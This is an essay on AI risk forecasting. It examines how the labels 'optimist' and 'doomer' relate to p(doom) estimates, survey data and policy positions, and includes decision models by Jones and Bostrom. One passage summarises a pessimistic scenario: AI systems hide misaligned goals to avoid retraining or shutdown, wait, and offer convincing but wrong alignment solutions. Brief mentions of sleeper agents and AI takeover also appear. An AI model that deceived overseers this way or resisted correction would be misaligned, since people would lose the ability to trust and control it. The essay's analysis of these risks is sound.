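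No group is right for every purpose, but a writer can avoid the problem by naming the group. When the writer hasn't named one, AI researchers are probably the least bad default. The sample is large, its members did not select themselves by their opinion of the risk, and their median is between the safety leaders' and the superforecasters'. Hubinger is clearly a pessimist compared with AI researchers, because he gives a higher probability to extinction alone within ten years than the median researcher gives to extinction or disempowerment at any time. He may be close to the middle among safety leaders, and he is an optimist compared with Marcus Williams.

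## What probability a label stands for

Two people in the same comparison group can share a label and still disagree enormously about the risk. Scott Alexander wrote in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) that the average online argument about AI risk was between someone who thought the chance of human extinction was zero and someone who thought it was any other number. He considered these the most important debates to have at the time, but the second group could include people with almost any estimate above zero.

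Alexander listed estimates from people worried about AI risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 2 percent and the philosopher William MacAskill gave 3. Paul Christiano gave 10 to 20 percent, and the average person working on alignment gave about 30. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave 35, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky gave 50 on a somewhat different question, and Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90. Alexander's own estimate was about 33 percent, though he admitted that it went back and forth more than he could justify.

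Someone who thinks the risk is zero may call all of these people doomers, although their highest figure is at least 45 times their lowest. Alexander used the word more narrowly. Only Yudkowsky's figure on his list was above 50 percent, and Alexander explained that he had trouble thinking of "other doomers" who were well known and had published a number. This suggests that his cut-off was around 50 percent. It is unclear from his title whether he saw himself as a mild doomer or as no doomer at all.

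### How those figures have changed

Some people on the list have since given new figures, some higher and some lower. Alexander now says about 20 percent, which is among the lowest estimates on the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. MacAskill has gone from 3 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. He still described himself as optimistic when he gave the higher figure, because he thought it was among the lowest in serious circles.

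Yudkowsky's side of the debate shows no sign of softening. In September 2026 his co-author, Nate Soares, said "the most likely outcome" was that literally everyone on the planet would die (Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*).

In September 2026, a day after he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit arm, Christiano wrote that he "now" saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In a series of public lectures that November, he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

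He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a lone person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but his definition doesn't require any deaths.

Christiano's 50 percent applies only if developers take the fastest path, so a headline presenting it as a rise from about 15 percent would be misleading. He said he hoped the real probability was much lower because developers wouldn't take that path. He still thought the risk was exceptionally high with realistic policies, but he gave no figure for that overall risk. He also said that any number would be a subjective opinion, because nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate one.

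Christiano gave other numbers on a podcast the same month. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that the risk of losing control in the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and would be significantly more than 10 percent if developers moved at full speed without precautions. Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nothing slowed development. In his September statement, he had written that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

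These statements are consistent because they concern different events, periods and conditions. But a writer who calls anyone above 20 percent a pessimist could classify Christiano either way, depending on which statement they quote.

### Seven people and their labels

The table lists people who have been called optimists, pessimists or doomers, either by themselves or by others. Each probability is the person's estimate closest in time to the label.

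| Person | Label, and who applied it | Credence | Event | Time span | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Unusually optimistic, in the summary of an interview with him | 10% | AI turns out unsafe if nobody makes extra efforts | None given | 2019 |
| Paul Christiano | Not a pessimist, according to a participant in the "AI Optimists" dispute | 10–20% | Total risk from AI | None given | 2022 |
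| William MacAskill | Optimistic, by himself | 10–20% | "Doom", not defined | None given | By 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Doomer, by critics he did not name; he rejects it | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | September 2025 |
| Scott Alexander | Less of a doomer than some, by himself; he headed his argument "A Case For Optimism" | 33% | Humanity dies | None given | March 2023 |
| Liron Shapira, host of *Doom Debates* | Doomer, by himself | About 50% | AI kills all of humanity | Within our lifetimes | 2025 |
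| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Doomer, by Alexander and many others | Over 90% | Human extinction | None given | 2023 |

In this table, figures range from 10 to 33 percent for people on the optimistic side and from 25 to over 90 percent for doomers. Where the ranges overlap, between 25 and 33 percent, Alexander made a case for optimism at 33 percent, while critics called Amodei a doomer although his figure was lower.

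The overlap comes from a label that somebody else applied. Only three people described themselves, and of these, the optimistic ones gave probabilities no higher than 33 percent, while the doomer gave at least 50 percent.

Both ranges would be wider if more people were included. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, has said that doom is his main prediction and put it at 90 to 99 percent. People who think the risk is negligible often give no number, so a table of credences leaves out many of the people whom the public would most readily call optimists. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, thinks the question is framed wrongly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that he is optimistic about "the p(doom) scenarios" but that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI*. The remark as Axios quotes it contains no number,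 though people sometimes credit Pichai with an estimate of about 10 percent.

Only one of the seven gave a time span, and the events range from everyone's death to things going badly. The figures also rest on different assumptions about prevention. Shah's 10 percent was for a world in which nobody makes extra efforts, while other people's figures include whatever they expect governments and companies to do. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or seriously restricting the technology. Two people who agree exactly on how dangerous AI is can therefore give very different numbers if only one of them trusts governments to act in time.

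### What happens when the cut-off moves

People who use these labels rarely state a cut-off, but it is sometimes clear from how they apply them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents to a forecasting survey as "pretty 'doom-y'" because three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, by contrast, defines pessimists as people with a p(doom) over 50 percent. That writer is optimistic that developers will solve alignment and calls their own p(doom) of about 10 percent low, though it is almost the same as Epoch AI's cut-off.

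The seven people in the table show how much this matters. In this example, a person exactly on the cut-off is neither an optimist nor a pessimist, and a range counts as its midpoint, so 10 to 20 percent counts as 15 percent.

| Cut-off | Optimists | Neither | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nobody | Nobody | All seven |
| 20% | Shah, Christiano, MacAskill | Nobody | Amodei, Alexander, Shapira, Yudkowsky |
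| 50% | Shah, Christiano, MacAskill, Amodei, Alexander | Shapira | Yudkowsky |

All seven count as pessimists if the cut-off is 5 percent, but if it is raised to 50 percent, five of them count as optimists with the same estimates. Shapira, who calls himself a doomer, is exactly at 50 percent, and only Yudkowsky is above it.

If Alexander's newer figure of 20 percent replaces his old one, he falls exactly at the middle cut-off. Christiano's 50 percent estimate would make him a pessimist at that cut-off too, if one ignores the condition attached to it. A newspaper would report that all seven are pessimists if it applied the 5 percent cut-off, but that only Yudkowsky is if it applied the 50 percent cut-off.

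The choice of threshold matters just as much in a proper sample. According to Hanania, about a quarter of AI researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a probability of 25 percent or more, and another quarter gave 1 percent or less. "Doomer" would therefore describe about a quarter of the field if the label started at 25 percent, and as many as three-quarters if it started just above 1 percent. Hanania concludes from the spread that the field can't agree on anything.

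### Dario Amodei's two labels

Dario Amodei has publicly given several probability estimates and has strong opinions about the labels, so his case shows particularly clearly what they leave out. At a conference in July 2023, the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked him whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI. Amodei gave a forecast instead of choosing a label. He guessed that things would go really well, but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). Oreskovic thought this would comfort or terrify people, depending on their outlook. At the same event, Amodei advised people not to "freak out" about existential risk, because it was not going to happen tomorrow.

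In September 2025 an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go really, really badly and a 75 percent chance that they would go really, really well. According to Axios, he had given the 25 percent figure before.

Taken literally, the two answers show that Amodei became more worried. Anything that goes really, really badly has also gone wrong, so if he thought in 2023 that the chance of things going wrong was at most 20 percent, he couldn't consistently have put the chance of them going really, really badly at 25 percent. But he gave both answers on stage. His figures are clearly rough, since the 25 and the 75 add up to 100 and leave no room for a future that is only fairly good or fairly bad.

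Between those two answers, on a podcast in July 2025, Amodei said that he got very angry when people called him a doomer. He did not name anyone who had, though the headline of Lichtenberg's (2025) article about the interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, might suggest that it was Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He attributed a different accusation to Huang, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie".

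Amodei's objection to "doomer" was mostly about motives. He imagined someone saying, "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down." He responded by talking about his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent within three or four years of his death. He said this was why he understands how urgently people need what AI could do for medicine. He also claimed that he and Anthropic had often explained the benefits of AI better than self-described optimists or accelerationists (people who want AI development to go as fast as possible). He called himself one of the most bullish people about how fast AI will improve.

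All of this is consistent with Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance of disaster. He is an optimist about what AI will be able to do and about the most likely outcome, since his estimate leaves a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster. He is also a pessimist compared with the median AI researcher. His figure equals the median of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026, though they answered a different question.

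Others think Amodei is too hopeful. Soares's statement that everyone dying is the most likely outcome implies that Amodei's 25 percent is far too low. Yudkowsky has said that researchers who accept his arguments but give lower estimates are like optimistic young scientists who charge ahead with no idea of the difficulties. Jacob Coxon, who worked for Amodei until September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of playing down how powerful their systems could become, according to the Los Angeles Times.

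The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* reports that in the same interview Amodei himself used "doomer" for people who claim one can logically prove that AI can't be made safe. He dismissed their arguments as "gobbledegook". His definition is much narrower than the sense he objected to, and most of the people in the table would not meet it.

### The balance and the tail

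Amodei's answers cover both whether he thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one and how likely he thinks the very worst outcomes are. "Optimist" usually describes only the first, while p(doom) measures only the second.

The balance of good and bad outcomes can rank people in the opposite order from p(doom). Suppose Anna gives 55 percent to a good outcome, 44 percent to a somewhat bad one (such as high unemployment and constant fraud), and 1 percent to extinction. Ben gives 75 percent to a very good outcome and 25 percent to extinction. Ben is the greater optimist by the balance, since he is more confident that things will go well, but his p(doom) is 25 times as high as Anna's.

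Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 percent and has also said of advanced AI that "most likely it'll be good", Axios reports. A writer could accurately quote either statement. In his essay, Alexander's best guess is also that humanity survives, at least for a while, because he expects AI systems that can help people prevent a catastrophe to arrive before any system that could cause one. He puts the risk at 33 percent to allow for the chance that he is wrong.

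Many AI researchers hold views of this kind. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents then divided 100 percentage points among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of the respondents, 68.3 percent rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call this group net optimists, and 48.4 percent of them gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Among the net pessimists, 58.6 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely good outcomes.

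From these figures, about 33 percent of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484) were net optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. In the whole sample, 57.8 percent gave them at least that chance. So if a reporter called everyone at 5 percent or above a pessimist or a doomer, about 57 percent of the people given that label (33 ÷ 57.8) would be net optimists.

Grace and colleagues conclude that an axis from optimism to pessimism can't represent such views. As further evidence, they note that 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Respondents who gave bad outcomes a high probability often gave good ones a high probability too, which makes sense if they expect AI to be extremely powerful.

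The survey's December 2024 round probably contains the same pattern, though press coverage has concentrated on extinction. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), for instance, doesn't give the share of net optimists. If that share was still about 68 percent, at least 19 percent of researchers were both net optimists and among the 51 percent whose p(doom) was 10 percent or more, because 68 and 51 add up to 119. The true overlap would almost certainly be larger, since an overlap of only 19 percent requires every net pessimist to have a p(doom) of 10 percent or more.

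Surveys that cover only whether AI's effects will be good on balance can mislead readers about how relaxed experts are. Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 percent of AI experts, but only 17 percent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. This shows that experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's effects, but not that they think catastrophe is very unlikely, because the question didn't cover catastrophe.

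### The case for keeping the labels

The labels are still somewhat informative. People who put the risk at 5 percent and people who put it at 95 percent usually disagree about how AI will develop, and readers can use a rough label to guess which view someone holds.

Alexander's essay describes two such pictures. In the optimistic one, there will be many generations of AI between today's systems and one that could kill everyone. Some of them will be as clever as the greatest human scientists and at least roughly under human control. People can use them to solve alignment, learn from smaller failures or build defences against the weapons a hostile AI might use.

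In the pessimistic picture, some of those helpers have goals slightly different from those their developers intended. They have worked out that the developers would retrain them or switch them off if this showed, so they behave well and wait. When asked to solve alignment, they provide a convincing but wrong solution. Waiting for a warning doesn't help either, because an AI that understands its position has no reason to fail in an obvious way.

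Alexander then lists the assumptions that separate the two. One is how soon AI systems become coherent, meaning that they pursue a single goal consistently instead of following a collection of habits. He expects people to muddle through if this happens only far above human intelligence, and to die if it happens at about the level of a clever human. Others are whether AI systems would cooperate with each other against humans, how hard it is to check somebody else's solution to alignment, and whether progress is gradual or sudden. On each of these Alexander leans towards the optimists. He is less hopeful that people would react sensibly if they caught a few sleeper agents, since they might treat each case as an isolated fault.

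He also asks how easy it would be to invent a weapon that kills everyone, which experts still disagree about. Soares suggested to Scripps News that a self-improving AI might create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, thought that a virus designed by AI would probably fail. He compared making one to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can bring down the whole model.

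People with different estimates interpret the same evidence differently. Someone near 5 percent tends to think that developers will find and fix the faults in AI, as engineers have done with other technologies, and sees a well-behaved chatbot as a sign that this is working. Someone near 95 percent expects a sufficiently capable AI to behave well until it no longer needs to, so the same chatbot does little to reassure them. A person's label therefore helps predict what they will say about the next model or accident.

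This defence has two weaknesses. The first is that people can reach 5 and 95 percent through the same argument. Suppose that a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn, such as someone building superintelligence, the system having goals of its own, and those goals differing from what people want. A person who gives each step a 60 percent chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 5 percent (0.6 to the sixth power). A person who gives each step 99 percent arrives at 94 percent. Both think that every step is more likely than not. At 80 percent per step the result is 26 percent, close to Amodei's figure. Many pessimists would reply that there are several routes to disaster, so a single chain gives too low a number. Alexander, for instance, thinks that hostile AI systems without a superweapon could wait until people had handed over the economy and the armed forces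 to them.

The other weakness is that most people in the table give estimates far from both 5 and 95 percent. A figure in the middle often means that a person hasn't decided between the two pictures. If the optimistic picture implies a 5 percent risk and the pessimistic one 95, a person who gives the pessimistic picture a probability of w has an overall credence of 5 + 90w percent. Amodei's 25 percent would then correspond to a 22 percent chance that the pessimists are right, and Alexander's 33 to about 31 percent. Shapira's 50 would mean that he finds the two pictures equally likely, although he calls himself a doomer. For these three, either label would describe one picture and leave out how seriously they take the other.

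## Why a label does not give the policy view

People often use "doomer" for someone who wants to slow AI down and "optimist" for someone who wants to build it. Critics of Scott Wiener's bill and Amodei's imagined accuser both used "doomer" this way. When AI Impacts asked researchers how fast they would like AI to progress, one commentator counted those who answered "much slower" as hardcore doomers, although the question did not mention catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives "doomer" and "accelerationist" as examples of name-calling in a debate that has begun to turn tribal. People treat these two words as opposites, although "doomer" in its older sense refers to a forecast and "accelerationist" refers to a policy view.

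A person's policy view depends partly on their forecast. It also depends on how much they think there is to gain and lose, and on whether they expect waiting to make AI safer.

### Whether to build at all

Suppose that humanity has to choose between building advanced AI and never building it. Let p be the probability of catastrophe if it builds, G the gain if AI goes well, and L the loss if it does not, both compared with a world without advanced AI. The expected value of building is (1 − p)G − pL. Building beats never building when this is above zero, which means when

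p < G / (G + L)

Clara puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks a catastrophe would be four times as bad as success would be good, so L = 4G. Her threshold is 20 percent, and since her estimate is below it, she should build. David puts the risk at only 2 percent but thinks a catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as success would be good. His threshold is 1 percent, so he should want a ban. Anyone who saw only their p(doom) figures would guess that Clara, not David, wanted to stop.

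How large the loss from extinction is relative to the gain from AI depends largely on a person's values. Someone who cares about everyone who might live over the next million years will see extinction as a far greater loss than someone who counts only people alive today. Someone with an incurable disease may have much more to gain from AI than a healthy person of the same age.

The p in the formula is also easy to confuse with a person's p(doom). A reader commenting on Hanania's essay pointed out that much of the probability people give to survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, and so neither causes extinction nor cures every disease. Suppose someone thinks there is a 4 percent chance that developers will build superhuman AI, and a 50 percent chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Her p(doom) is 2 percent. But the relevant p for deciding whether anyone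 should build superhuman AI is 50 percent, so she could reasonably want to forbid it.

One view in the same discussion is that a 2 percent risk and a 17 percent risk call for very similar policies, because people should try to reduce either one by several orders of magnitude.

### Whether to wait

Most proposals are about when and how to build AI, and only some would rule it out for good. Suppose that waiting lowers the risk from p to p′ and has a cost, c, such as the deaths that better medicine would have prevented in the meantime. Each bit of probability that moves from catastrophe to success replaces a loss of L with a gain of G. So waiting pays when

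(p − p′)(G + L) > c

With G = 1 and L = 9, a fall in the risk from 10 to 8 percent is worth 0.02 × 10, or 0.2. A person with these beliefs should accept a delay that loses up to a fifth of what humanity could gain from AI. Another person puts the risk at 90 percent but thinks waiting would not change it, so by this formula delay is worth nothing to her. She would prefer that nobody ever built AI, but if she thinks a ban is impossible, she has little reason to campaign for a pause, apart from the few extra years it might give everyone.

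So the size of the risk matters less than how far waiting would lower it. This is also why someone can support a pause by every company but oppose a pause by only one. If one company stops and its rivals don't, the risk might fall from 10 to 9.9 percent, which is worth only 0.01 with the same G and L. If they all stop and it falls to 8 percent, the pause is worth 0.2. Someone who puts the cost at 0.1 in either case should reject the lone pause and support the joint one.

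Waiting can also make things worse if p′ is higher than p. A badly designed pause might hold back careful developers while careless ones catch up. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how to govern it. Some explained why particular remedies might be worse than the problem. A reader who knew only that a researcher was among the twenty could not tell which remedy that researcher supported.

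### Jones on growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones modeled a version of this choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his basic model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. Society can stop using AI at any point, which ends both the growth and the risk. People then stay as rich as they have become. Jones values a year of life today at about six times what a person consumes in that year.

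Another year of AI is worth having as long as 10 percent more consumption outweighs a 1 percent chance of losing everything. The two balance when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. A year of life starts out worth six times a year's consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion, which economists write as γ (gamma). The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value.

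Society should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, and a year of life is worth (6 + ln x) times consumption, where x is consumption as a multiple of today's. That reaches ten when people are about 55 times as rich as now, which takes 40 years and carries an accumulated extinction risk of about 33 percent. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth (7x − 1) times consumption, which reaches ten when people are only 57 percent richer than now. That takes about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of about 4 percent. Two people who agree on the growth rate and the extinction risk could therefore still disagree about whether to run AI for 40 years or for less than five, because they assume different values of γ.

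Risk aversion (γ) matters as much if AI is a single gamble with unlimited wealth as the prize. If γ is 2 and a year of life today counts as 6 units of wellbeing, no amount of wealth can raise it above 7, so people would be staking 6 units to gain at most 1. The gamble is worth taking only if the risk is below 1/7, or about 14 percent. If γ is 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the threshold falls to about 8 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should therefore take the gamble if γ is 2 and refuse it if γ is 3. If γ is 1, there is no ceiling, and a large enough fortune would justify almost any risk.

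Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider it unrealistic that wellbeing could rise without limit. They calculate what a benevolent planner would choose for humanity, and conclude that with realistic risk aversion the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If nobody could eliminate that risk, the planner might refuse to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. If wellbeing had no limit, the planner might accept the gamble, as in Jones's model, but would still pay large sums to make it safer. An economist persuaded by their argument could have a very low p(doom) and still want far more spending on safety, or even a ban.

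Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI would lengthen their lives as well as make them richer, because the longer lives would help offset the risk of death.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to start the current debate about extinction, and many of the people now called doomers learned the argument from him. Yet *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". His case centres on longer life. Everyone now alive will die of something if medicine does not improve, so he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

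The paper takes a person-affecting stance, which here means counting only what happens to people who already exist. In its simplest model, people have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they can expect about 1,400 years. Success would add 1,360 years and failure would take away 40, so in this model superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk of failure below 1,360/1,400, or about 97 percent. This does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, because the model ignores, among other things, how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that a person's thousandth year is worth less to them than their fiftieth.

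Bostrom's later models account for extra years becoming less valuable, people caring less about the distant future, changes in the quality of life, and progress in safety during the wait. Giving more weight to the worst off makes the best date even earlier, presumably because the old and the sick are least able to wait. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the resulting advice for many model settings, which is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Such a pause makes sense if researchers can learn much more about safety once they have the actual system to study.

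In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, despite its statement that it supports no particular policy. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance was correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered, but he thought it worth studying because it might be part of a more plausible view. Another commenter complained that such an important assumption should have been stated first. A reply, apparently also from Bostrom, said that the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", already states it, and that governments usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

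In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and called accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He made the same charge against a recent paper by Amodei. Some critics therefore call Amodei a doomer, while at least one considers him an accelerationist.

Häggström has a point about how readers will use the paper, but its result depends on leaving out future generations. Bostrom says in the introduction to the forum version that he planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's whole future, but left it out for length. Anyone who thinks humanity could otherwise flourish for millions of years would add all those lives to L, and the threshold would fall from 97 percent to almost nothing. Bostrom's paper gives no reason to think his own p(doom) is low, since the policy it describes could suit someone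 who puts the risk at 50 percent.

The people who decide whether to deploy AI can also have a different threshold for acceptable risk than everyone else. The forum essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Such people may respond to better safety techniques by launching AI sooner, so those techniques may not always reduce the overall risk.

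### People in all four corners

Some people who assign a high probability to AI catastrophe support restraint and others support building, and the same is true of people who assign a low probability. The grid separates high from low at 10 percent, the median among AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey.

| | Wants AI slowed, stopped or kept out of some uses | Builds AI or wants others to build it |
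|---|---|---|
| **Under 10 percent, or doubtful about the danger** | Heidy Khlaaf, November 2026: criticises talk of extinction without measurable evidence, but warns against using AI to run nuclear systems | Donald Trump, September 2026: calls the warnings a hoax and backs fast development |
| **10 percent or more** | Nate Soares, September 2026: thinks everyone's death is the most likely outcome and wants an international ban on superintelligence. AI Futures Project, July 2026: wants superintelligence delayed to 2040 | Dario Amodei, September 2025: 25 percent, while running Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, September 2026: over 10 percent within a decade, while leading a team at Anthropic |

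The AI Futures Project is the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, and Scott Alexander's p(doom) of 20 percent is among the lowest on its team. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's new proposal accepts that people will eventually build superintelligence, and recommends slowing the work so that the world is ready. Soares wants to go further, but a reader who heard both him and the project called doomers might think they had the same plan.

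Khlaaf is the least certain entry because she gives no number. She is a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a summary of interviews in *WIRED*, she thinks that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Doubting the evidence for extinction doesn't necessarily mean she gives it a low probability, and she wants restraint in a particular use of AI, which is narrower than a general slowdown. But her position shows that someone unconvinced by p(doom) can still oppose much of what AI companies want to do.

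In the same article Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, calls for slower development of the most advanced systems so that society can prepare protections. He also warns about the concentration of power and describes the race between the United States and China as a struggle for dominance. Someone with any p(doom) could share his worry about concentrated power and want the same slowdown.

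Outsiders find the bottom right corner hardest to understand. Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both worked at Anthropic and publicly agreed about the danger, yet Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low", so he can work on today's systems without thinking that they are about to kill anyone. Someone who believes that other companies would build the same systems less carefully may also think that leaving would raise the risk, and a person with a very high credence has the most reason to care about that. Coxon evidently did not think such arguments justified what the companies were doing. He and Hubinger may disagree about what one employee can change, and readers could not learn that from either man's estimate of the chance of extinction.

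### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies moved towards the left of the grid, at least in what they said. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. The following weekend, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for slower development and warned that AI could soon improve itself and escape human control. Amodei argued in an essay that self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI if developers pursued it without enough safeguards.

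All three were still running companies that build the technology. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher, called the current pace "frankly terrifying" and said no single company or country could solve the problem alone. Someone with this view can consistently keep building while rejecting the lone pause in the earlier example and supporting the joint one.

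Calling for a slowdown is also convenient for a company head, who can do so without having to slow their own company down. Connor Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Kommersant points out a legal obstacle too, since an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow down could look like collusion under American antitrust law. A public call for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of what someone wants than a decision to slow down at their own expense would be.

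Even so, if "doomer" means someone who wants to slow AI, these statements make the word cover the heads of three of the best-known AI companies, including one who gets angry when people call him a doomer. It would no longer distinguish Amodei from Soares. If the word describes a forecast instead, what the three men said about pace isn't enough to show whether it fits them. In 2025 Amodei was building AI while putting the risk at 25 percent, and a year later he was calling for a slower pace. He may have become more worried, or come to think that a joint slowdown was more achievable.

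### What researchers and the public want

The best data on the pace that AI researchers prefer come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, conducted in October 2023. In it, 675 researchers answered a question about what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful about humanity's future. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not have to worry about careful developers falling behind. Slower progress was the choice of 34.7 percent (4.8 percent much slower, 29.9 percent somewhat slower), while 38.4 percent chose faster progress (22.8 percent somewhat faster, 15.6 percent much faster) and 26.9 percent chose the current speed.

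In the same survey, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, a larger share than wanted slower progress. AI Impacts randomly assigned different questions to different respondents, so the groups should have been similar. If they were, at least 6 percent of researchers, and perhaps 17 percent or more, put the risk at 10 percent or higher without wanting AI to slow down.

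They agreed much more about safety research. Seventy percent thought society should prioritize it more than it did at the time, and only 8 percent thought society should prioritize it less. Under the same assumption, at least 35 percent of researchers wanted more safety research but did not want slower progress. Neither "optimist" nor "doomer" describes this group well, because its members want to continue at least as fast as before and also to take the danger more seriously. In a later survey of AI researchers that Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent said it should.

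In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The result matches the previous month's Cybernews survey of 103 researchers. Alliancy gives the breakdown: nearly 40 percent wanted to slow down, 15.7 percent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. The apparent shift from 2023, when 34.7 percent wanted slower progress, is large but uncertain, because a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if it is random, the question was different, and Cybernews asked it a few weeks after Coxon's resignation.

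The survey is more useful for comparing people's forecasts with the policies they want. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 48.5 percent of the respondents expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long run, and about 29 percent expected a bad effect. About 55 percent wanted a slowdown or a halt, so at least a quarter of all respondents wanted a slowdown or halt without expecting a bad effect. A little over four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century a chance of 10 percent or more, so roughly one in ten or more must have wanted a slowdown or halt while giving a chance below 10 percent, which puts them in the same corner of the grid as Khlaaf.

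Their reasons may have little to do with AI escaping control. When Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9 percent of respondents chose malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and 28.2 percent chose effects such as economic upheaval and the concentration of power. Fewer chose systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, the danger most p(doom) arguments are about.

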